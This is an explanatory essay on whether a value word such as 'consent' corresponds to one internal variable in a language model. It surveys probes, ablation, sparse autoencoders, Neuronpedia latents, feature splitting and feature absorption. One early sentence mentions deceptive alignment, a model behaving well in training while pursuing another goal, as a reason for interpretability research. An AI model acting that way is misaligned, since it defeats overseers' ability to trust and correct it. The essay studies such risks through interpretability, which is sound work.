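# Whether a value word such as "consent" has a single counterpart inside a language model

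## What would it mean for a value word to correspond to one thing inside a model?

Large language models write text by predicting it one piece at a time. The companies that build them publish documents on how the models should behave, which use ordinary value words such as "harm", "fairness" and "consent". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, defines deception as an attempt to create "false beliefs in someone's mind that they haven't consented to" and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. "Whether consent was given" is also among the factors it lists as affecting the weight of a possible harm, with the example of a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) barred its assistant from depicting "illegal or non-consensual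 sexual activities" outside scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, announced a later version that organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization.

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, the process that adjusts the numbers inside the network. Whatever "consent" comes to stand for inside the model is a product of that process, not a rule that a programmer wrote in code. On the document's public page, Anthropic says that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that the behaviour may not always live up to it. The company also expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role that human text plays in training. If that expectation is right, something inside the model should correspond to the word.

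Suppose a model goes through hospital records and flags every operation done without the patient's consent. It may be responding to the lack of consent or to the lack of a signed form, which nearly always goes with it. Either would produce the same flags except in unusual cases, such as a patient who signed while sedated or one who agreed aloud but never signed. Someone checking the model could try to think of every such case in advance, or they could find the variable inside the model that the flags depend on and see whether it tracks consent or paperwork.

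The search for such variables belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Another reason to look inside a model, according to the survey, is that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

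### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. An activation is the list of numbers the network produces at one layer for one token. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation for "signed" can depend on who signed and what state they were in.

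An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, scaled to length 1 for convenience. The dot product $x \cdot v$, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, measures how far an activation $x$ extends along a direction $v$. Researchers interpret a large value as a sign that whatever the direction represents is strongly present.

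That something could be a direction in the model's activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent meaningful concepts this way, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) took it as a starting point for studying Claude 3 Sonnet. For consent, the hypothesis predicts a direction along which activations extend far when the text involves consent and little when it does not. It does not by itself predict that there is only one such direction, so a concept could have several.

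The simplest way to look for the direction is to train a probe, a classifier that reads a labelled property from activations. Researchers collect passages, have people mark each as involving consent or not, record the activations $x$ at some layer, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the consent passages. Barez and colleagues trace the method's popularity to 2016 to 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the information present in activations, such as sentence length and syntactic category.

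A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Ablation removes a component or direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it changes the activation $x$ to $x - (x \cdot v)v$, whose projection onto $v$ is zero. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving $x + \alpha v$, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

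Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example to explain what researchers can claim from each kind of result. If activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since some other concept in earlier layers could be affecting both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, then intervening there has an effect under the conditions of the test, but this is not enough to claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also point to cases in which a probe is highly accurate but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

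### Superposition

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model deals with far more than a thousand concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

The smallest instructive case has three features, A, B and C, in a flat plane. Give each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5. When several features are active, their directions add up, and the readings look like this:

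| Active, each at strength 1 | Reading along A | Reading along B | Reading along C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its reading is correct, and treating negative readings as zero removes the false signal on the other two. When B is also active, A's reading drops by half, although A is as strong as before. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are.

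The scheme is tolerable when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then when A is active there is about a 2% chance that B or C is active too, so A is read correctly about 98% of the time. If each is active on half of all tokens, A is read incorrectly on three quarters of the tokens where it is active.

High dimensions also help keep the overlap between features small. Two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.01 in size, and far more than 10,000 directions can have overlaps that small. Even with 300 features active at strength 1, the random overlaps add up to an error of only about 0.17 on a reading that should be 1.

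You can't always tell from an activation alone which features are active, and this matters for the search for consent. The three directions in the plane sum to zero, so A at strength 1 gives exactly the same activation as A at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1. Researchers prefer the explanation with A alone because they assume that few features are active at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

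The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds this assumption into a method. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Templeton and colleagues used the following form. An encoder computes how strongly each unit $i$ fires on an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{enc}_i$ is a vector of weights for the unit, $b^{enc}_i$ is a number that shifts its threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per unit, each in proportion to how strongly the unit fired:

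$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using units, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the decoder vectors to match, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. In the example of the plane, with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ for using A alone and $4\lambda$ for using A at 2 and the others at 1. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower with A alone.

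Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionary sizes (numbers of units) of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. On an average token, fewer than 300 units were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAEs therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and a variable for consent could go unnoticed there. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the units never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

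Templeton and colleagues call these units "features", which is common but confusing. "Latent" is a better word for a unit of an SAE, because a feature is a property of the model's own representation, and a latent may or may not capture it. A latent consists of a rule for when it fires, set by the encoder, and a direction it adds, set by the decoder. The SAE is trained after the language model, on recordings of the model's activations, and the model runs without it.

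Even in a well-known success, a latent may not match a feature of the model exactly. One latent in the largest SAE activates most strongly almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use weak activation to represent low confidence or a related idea, that features on overlapping directions may be interfering with one another, or that the SAE may be separating features poorly. The latent captures a feature accurately under some of these explanations but only roughly under others.

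*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out a second ambiguity in "feature". Sometimes the word refers to something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to what that thing represents, such as the bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Someone looking for the counterpart of the word "consent" inside a model is looking for a vehicle whose content is consent, the thing that patients give and withhold.

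### The uniqueness claim

The claim is that *for a given model and a given value word, exactly one internal variable meets the conditions for being what the word names.* An internal variable is any quantity that can be computed from the model's activations, such as how far an activation extends along a direction or where it lies within some larger set of dimensions. We call a variable a candidate if it fits well enough to be proposed.

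The claim that a value word corresponds to one thing inside a model means little until someone states what would make it true. People who talk of "the consent feature" usually have three conditions in mind, often without separating them.

The variable should vary with correct use of the word, so that it is high where competent speakers would say there is consent and low where they would say there is none, even in passages where the word never occurs. For a latent, this involves two tests. Specificity is whether consent is present whenever the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues measured it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating examples per latent against a written rubric. Sensitivity is whether the latent fires whenever consent is present. They found this harder to measure, so a latent's good published score may reflect only specificity, which is half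 of what this condition requires.

They also expect the variable to drive behaviour in a way that makes sense. If one lowers it while the model reads the hospital records, the model should start to flag operations that patients agreed to. A change that only garbles the output would not count.

They also expect the variable to be about consent, rather than signed forms, the absence of protest, or something else that tends to accompany consent. Philosophers have rival theories of what makes an internal state be about one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues report one requirement from the debate over whether models have beliefs: the system must use the information a state carries, in a way that suits the state's content. Someone could hold that tracking consent and driving behaviour appropriately is enough to make a variable about consent. Others think that a state could pass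 every test anyone has run and still be about signed forms. How many candidate variables count as being about consent depends partly on who is right.

One also needs a standard for when two variables are the same. Doubling the length of a direction does not make it a different variable, and Joshi and colleagues treat solutions that differ only in scale or in the order of the variables as equivalent. It is less clear whether a quantity that layer 20 passes unchanged to layer 21 counts as one variable or two. A very fine standard makes the uniqueness claim false for trivial reasons, so a fair test has to ignore such differences.

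One way the claim can fail is that no variable meets all the conditions. For example, one direction might track consent very well, but ablating it might change nothing. Another might control the flags on the hospital records but track signatures instead of consent.

Several variables may also meet the conditions equally well. A small dictionary might contain one latent for consent where a larger one has separate latents for medical, sexual and legal consent. This is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers treat such findings as a problem because they assume that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and that this assumption is open to question.

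If several candidates remain, though, that does not yet prove that uniqueness has failed. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them will never tell them apart, but a magnet will. Two candidates for consent might differ in the same way, and a better experiment would then eliminate one. But if both meet all the conditions, the uniqueness claim is false, however much more data anyone collects.

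## What turns up when one looks for "consent" in published feature catalogues?

Anyone can look up "consent" on Neuronpedia, a website that gives each latent in its collections of SAEs a dashboard with a short label, the tokens the latent promotes and how often it fires. The collections cover models whose weights anyone can download. Google's *Gemma Scope* is a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. *Llama Scope* contains SAEs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the later Gemma 3 family. Neuronpedia also has several sets for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

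Latents with "consent" in the label are easy to find. Here are six, with the labels slightly shortened. "IT" in a model's name means Google trained the model further to follow instructions.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Machine-written label | Among the tokens it promotes | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 34 | 131k | consent and consensual topics | "consenting", "voluntary", "willingly" | 0.048% of tokens |
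| Gemma-2-2B, layer 21 | 16k | the concept of consent in legal and health contexts | "Cons", "Kons", "Constellation" | 0.096% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 32k | terms related to consent | "consent", "opt", "informed" | 0.029% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 9 | 131k | lack of consent or permission in relationships | "consulted", "consultation", "consent" | 0.155% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | 16k | non-consensual relationships and sexual violence | "calitate", "NgModule", "social" | 0.438% |
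| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 25k | references to the concept of consent | "consent", "decree", "authorizing" | 0.024% |

At its last step, a language model scores every token $t$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector $u_t$. Tokens with high scores are likely to come next. To list the tokens a latent promotes, one applies the same step to the latent's decoder direction $d$ and ranks the tokens by $u_t \cdot d$. Each product is roughly how much the latent would raise that token's score if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged. The layers in between do change it, so the list is usually more informative for latents near the end of the model. The scale of these products also varies between models, so a latent that scores 0.37 for "consent" in Llama isn't necessarily weaker than one that scores 0.96 in GPT-2.

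The firing rate is the share of tokens in a text sample on which the latent is above zero. For Gemma-2-27B, the sample has 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a rate of 0.048% is about 1,500 tokens.

### What the latents respond to

The Gemma-2-27B latent looks like the best match for "consent", since "voluntary" and "willingly" are related to "consenting" in meaning but not in spelling. But a second Neuronpedia label, from a different labelling model, describes the latent as a detector for the root "consens", as in "consensual" or "non-consensual". If that label is right, the latent fires on both "consensual" and its opposite.

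That is a problem for the uniqueness claim. A variable for consent should be high where somebody consented and low where nobody did, but this latent would be high whenever consent comes up. Most of the labels in the table also describe topics. In the hospital records, a topic latent would fire on both "the patient consented" and "the patient never consented". It might not fire on a description of a patient who nodded and held out an arm.

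The Gemma-2-2B latent may have more to do with spelling than with consent. The ten top promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it all begin with "cons" or "kons", in various capitalizations, and "consent" is not among them. Layer 21 is near the end of the 26-layer model, so the latent could be preparing the model to write any word that starts with "cons". It could also be a real detector of consent whose direction happens to lie close to the output vectors of similarly spelled tokens. Running the model on passages about constellations and conservatives would help distinguish these explanations, because a detector of consent should not activate on them.

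The latent behind "Opt" on the Llama list seems to make the string "opt" more likely regardless of its meaning. Neuronpedia also lists "/opt" and ".opt" for that latent, and these look more like pieces of file paths and code than references to opting in and out, which is close to consent in the sense of privacy law.

In other latents, "permission" scores higher than "consent". Neuronpedia gives scores of 3.93 for "permission" and 2.02 for "consent" in a GPT-2 latent at layer 0, with "authorization", "licence" and "permit" further down the list. For a Llama latent at layer 26, it gives 0.73 for "permission" and 0.51 for "consent". The two ideas overlap but differ in the cases that matter. A hospital's board can permit an operation, but only the patient can consent to it, so a variable that combined the two ideas would be high for an operation that the board approved and the patient refused.

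Other latents concern the absence of consent. Besides the one at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia has a Llama latent labelled as relating to scenes of non-consensual sexual violence. It fires on 0.014% of tokens, about a thirtieth of the Gemma latent's rate, although the two rates may come from different samples of text. Its promoted tokens don't help confirm the label, because "unwanted" is on the list but ties at 0.06 with code fragments such as "startDate".

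These latents may matter more to a model's behaviour than any latent for consent itself. A model could follow the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec against depicting non-consensual sexual activities by using a variable for violation, without needing one for consent given. A latent also can't go below zero, so an inactive consent latent could mean either that consent is absent or that the text is about something unrelated. It is therefore unclear whether the counterpart of "consent" should be a variable for its presence, its absence, or both.

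### How the labels come about

A dictionary has too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers run a large sample of text through the model, collect the passages in which a latent fires, and use another language model to describe what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia uses several versions of this method. In one, the labelling model receives tokens paired with activation strengths. In another, it also receives the tokens the latent promotes.

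Neuronpedia's labels for the same latent can differ. For the latent at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, one label is about a *lack* of consent or permission and another is simply "permission, consent, knowledge". Both would fit if the latent fires on phrases like "without her knowledge or consent", and "without being consulted" would explain the top promoted token, but this is a guess. Either label alone would mislead someone looking for the latent. The three labels for a latent at layer 20 of the same model are harder to reconcile. One is about consent and ethics in research, another is about words followed by commas, "as" or auxiliary verbs, and the third is a list of words, including "additional", "often" and "obtained".

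Labels also tend to describe what activates a latent most strongly. Neuronpedia labels one unit at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B "consent". The unit belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of one component of the model from that component's input. It fires on 1.562% of tokens, about 32 times the rate of the Gemma-2-27B latent on a sample from the same collection of text. Ordinary prose does not mention consent that often, so most of the unit's firing must be on something else, though the word may well be what activates it most strongly.

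A label can also be broader than the pattern it describes. Neuronpedia labels a Llama latent at layer 15 as being about user consent and access control in digital systems. The latent promotes "Bob" and "Alice", the stock names for the two parties in textbook cryptography examples. Access control fits that pattern, but the labelling model seems to have added consent.

Even an accurate label may not match the tokens a latent promotes, because the label describes when the latent fires, while the tokens depend on the direction it adds. A latent can fire on talk of consent and promote whatever usually follows, such as "decree" in "consent decree". In early layers, the promoted tokens may make no sense. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, according to Neuronpedia, a latent with a label about informed consent promotes "Comments", a comma and "Charter". Layer depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because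 the same dictionary on Neuronpedia has a latent for obtaining permission or consent that promotes "comply", "permits" and "Consent".

The newer catalogue has the same problem. One Gemma 3 latent is labelled "freely given consent", the closest label here to what a specification would need, but Neuronpedia lists "condemnation", "borderRadius" and "intangible" among the tokens the latent promotes. Another is labelled "express consent or permission", but Neuronpedia lists "Consent" among the tokens that latent suppresses. Its firing rate rounds to 0.000% on a sample of about 122 million tokens, so the label rests on fewer than about 600 tokens.

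One way researchers test labels is detection, in which a language model reads a label and a set of passages and tries to pick out the passages where the latent fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this method to score labels for SAEs with about 32,000 latents, using 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it did not. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, which isn't far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

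A high score doesn't show on its own that a latent reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. They labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the latent's label. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored clearly worse, near chance.

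This seems to happen because a random network still treats the same token consistently. If every "consent" enters as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent that fires on it, and a labelling model can correctly describe that latent as "the word consent", even though the network has learned nothing about consent. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those in the trained models fired on more distinct tokens at later layers. For the word "consent", then, the useful latents are those that fire on passages where the word does not occur, but the label rarely shows whether a latent does this.

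### The same layer with two dictionary sizes

The six latents in the table come from six models and six layers. They show that many variables could arguably be called "consent", but they can't show feature splitting, because any difference between two rows may be due to the model or the layer. Looking for splitting requires two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model. Google offers only one dictionary size at each of the three layers it covers in Gemma-2-27B, so we can't make that comparison for the best-looking latent. But it offers two sizes, one eight times as large as the other, at layer 20 of both Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-9B-IT.

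| Model, layer 20 | Dictionary size | Label | Fires on | Average latent in that dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 16,384 | informed consent and communication in a study | 0.460% | 0.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 16,384 | consent and ethics in research studies | 0.788% | 0.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 131,072 | data privacy and consent agreements | 0.022% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | informed consent processes in studies | 0.584% | 0.42% |
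| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | ethics and consent in research studies | 0.088% | 0.09% |

Most of the drop in firing rate from the smaller to the larger dictionary follows from dictionary size, although the drop and the similar labels look like splitting at first. If an SAE has $M$ latents and $L$ of them are active on an average token, the average latent fires on a share $L/M$ of tokens. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, $L$ is 91 in the small dictionary and 81 in the large one, which gives the 0.56% and 0.06% in the last column. The average latent in the large dictionary therefore fires about nine times less often, regardless of subject. The consent latent that Neuronpedia lists in the large dictionary fires 21 times less often than the informed-consent latent in the small one, so it is narrow even for its own dictionary. In Gemma-2-9B the drop is about 6.6-fold, against 4.8-fold for the average latent. That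 pair is a poorer test because $L$ goes from 68 to 114, so the dictionaries differ in sparsity as well as size.

The promoted tokens suggest that the two Gemma-2-9B latents may not be about the same thing. For the latent in the small dictionary, Neuronpedia lists "clinical", "researcher" and "participant". For the one in the large dictionary, it lists "adheres", "conforms", and the Polish and Dutch words for "according to". The second list looks like the wording medical papers use to state that a study followed ethical rules, and consent may be only one of the things such statements mention.

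Bloom's *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small* published SAEs of several sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2, including 768, 12,288 and 49,152 units. On Neuronpedia, the 49,152-unit SAE has a latent for agreement or consent that fires on 0.007% of tokens and promotes "indemn" and "agreement", which suggests contracts. A separate dictionary of 24,576 units for the same layer has a latent for consent, assistance and the involvement of authorities, which fires on 0.601% of tokens and promotes "permission", "complicity" and "consent". The same dictionary has a second candidate, a latent for granting permissions or rights that promotes "amnesty" and "immunity".

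Searching by label can't show that any of these small latents is a piece of a larger one. To test that, one would check whether the narrow latent fires on a subset of the tokens that activate the broad one, and whether their decoder directions are close. A label search also misses related latents. If a latent for informed consent split into five, one of the five might be labelled "hospital forms" and not appear in a search for "consent".

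Even a full comparison of SAE sizes within Gemma Scope couldn't show whether a different random seed, the number that fixes an SAE's weights before training, would have produced the same latents for consent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

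## Why do features split when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first reported feature splitting in 2023. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one latent for it. A larger one had three separate latents, for letters in base64 text, for digits, and for base64 that encodes plain text. A latent for mathematical text in general likewise split into latents for narrower kinds of mathematics.

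In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compare feature splitting with a finding that looks similar but may be different. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. A "medical consent" latent that appears only in a larger dictionary could therefore be a piece of the smaller dictionary's consent latent, or something the smaller dictionary missed altogether. A latent can also split in more than one way, and each would look different for consent.

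### How a general latent falls silent

Suppose a model represents consent as a vector $p$ of length 1. When the consent is medical, the model adds a second vector $m$, also of length 1 and at right angles to $p$. The activation is then $p + m$ for medical consent and $p$ for other kinds. Consent is the parent feature and medical consent is the child, because medical consent never appears without consent.

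A researcher would hope for a dictionary with one latent for $p$ and another for $m$, both of which fire on a medical passage. But if the medical latent adds $p + m$ instead of $m$, it can rebuild the activation of a medical passage by itself, with one active latent instead of two, as long as the general latent doesn't fire there. The general latent doesn't fire if its encoder weights are $p - m$, since $(p - m) \cdot (p + m) = 1 - 1 = 0$. It still fires on other kinds of consent, since $(p - m) \cdot p = 1$.

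| Passage | Activation | Separate latents: general, medical | Medical latent adds $p + m$: general, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other consent | $p$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Medical consent | $p + m$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. On a medical passage, the penalty is $2\lambda$ with separate latents. With the combined latent it is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, because the penalty scales with the length of the decoder vector and $p + m$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. If 40% of the passages about consent are medical, the combined latent lowers the average penalty across all passages about consent from $1.4\lambda$ to about $1.17\lambda$.

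Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption. They also proved that training can get there gradually. Let the general latent have encoder weights $p - \delta m$ and the medical latent have the direction $m + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). On a medical passage, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the medical one at 1, and the rebuilt activation is

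$$(1-\delta)\,p + (m + \delta p) = p + m$$

for every value of $\delta$. Their version of the penalty counts only how strongly the latents fire, which gives $2 - \delta$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The same holds if the length of the decoder vector counts too, since $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ also falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

To test whether training really produces this behavior, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only in the presence of another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate where the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE had one latent per feature,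 so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result.

Absorption is sometimes only partial. In one variant, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. In another, where the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. A general consent latent might therefore fire weakly on hospital records, and a researcher who ignored weak firing would miss it.

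Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general reason to expect absorption. In an idealised version of the problem, where each activation gets the best possible set of latent strengths, Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only while another is active. Such a dictionary could not contain both a "consent" latent and a "medical consent" latent that turns on only alongside it, even if the model had exactly those two features. Finding no such pair in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy of concepts.

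Dorrell also argues that as the dictionary gets extremely wide, the categories become finer until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The argument requires about n²/2 latents for n activations, more than anyone will use in practice, but it implies that the objective itself sets no natural level of detail at which splitting stops.

Under absorption, a general consent latent should survive but fail to fire on the kinds of consent that have their own latents. It would still fire only on consent, so its specificity could stay high while its sensitivity fell. It would miss more cases as the dictionary grew, although some researchers claim that parent features return in very large dictionaries. If medical consent had its own latent, ablating the general latent while the model processes hospital records would change nothing, because the general latent would already be at zero.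 A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of consent.

### A test with first letters

It is hard to show that a consent latent has gaps, because people disagree about what counts as consent. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters, where the correct answer is not in dispute. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word, and compared the probes with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

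None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In one SAE at layer 3, a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a latent fires on most of the words it should and on few others. This latent fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead.

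The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it changed the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. Once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information carried by the "short" latent.

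They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some that they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in dictionaries with fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text.

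Splitting can also be harmless. At layer 0, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Someone who wants to detect the letter can use both. To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

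The same procedure would work for consent if people first labelled a large set of passages. A jump in the score when going from one latent to several would reveal a split. Passages where an ordinary probe detects consent but the general latent does not activate would be candidates for absorption. Ablating other latents on those passages would show which one carries the information. Unlike first letters, however, consent has disputed cases, which the labels would have to settle first.

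### New information and combined latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether the extra latents in a large dictionary are pieces of old ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared the decoder direction of each latent in a larger dictionary with every decoder direction in a smaller one. They classed a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), and otherwise as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it carries information the smaller dictionary already has.

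Leask and colleagues then moved latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction of the activations. Adding reconstruction latents generally made it worse, because the SAE then added the same information twice, so they swapped these in for the similar old latents instead. By alternating additions and swaps, they turned the 768-latent SAE into the 12,288-latent one through three intermediate sizes, and on average each step reduced the error.

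The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 latents with no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, and the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing something about "make sure", rather than just describing it coarsely.

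Researchers could apply stitching to the consent latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The result would depend somewhat on the cut-off, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. A latent for consent to data processing might be novel, in which case the larger dictionary would be more complete and no feature would have split.

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one per combination, so only one fires. The same could happen with consent if a model separately represented how someone consents (by signing, speaking or gesturing) and the setting (medical, sexual or legal). Unlike absorption,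 this doesn't require a parent feature, since the features can be independent of one another.

If a latent is a combination, researchers should be able to take it apart. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 units, with an average of four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E unit also fits absorption, since a latent for a particular name could have taken over the first-letter feature.

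The evidence for these units is good but incomplete. Given only descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five for 73% of a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the units also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the units leave out a good deal of each latent. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

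If large dictionaries combine features in this way, they may have latents for "patient signed a form" and "partner said yes" but none for consent in general. A meta-SAE might then find a unit for agreement that both latents share. Because that unit belongs to the meta-SAE, one would still need to test whether the language model uses its direction.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, so the month depends on a position in a plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) analyzes what happens when an SAE reconstructs such a feature from latents that each add one direction.

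Suppose the feature occupies $d$ dimensions, its activations have size $t$, and the SAE can use at most $k$ latents at a time to rebuild them. Let $N$ be the smallest number of latents with which it can always get within an error $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is less than $d$, then

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the error. The theorem assumes that the feature's activations fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius $t$, and that the error is below a limit set by the size of that patch. If $k$ is at least $d$, the problem disappears, and $d$ latents can rebuild the feature exactly.

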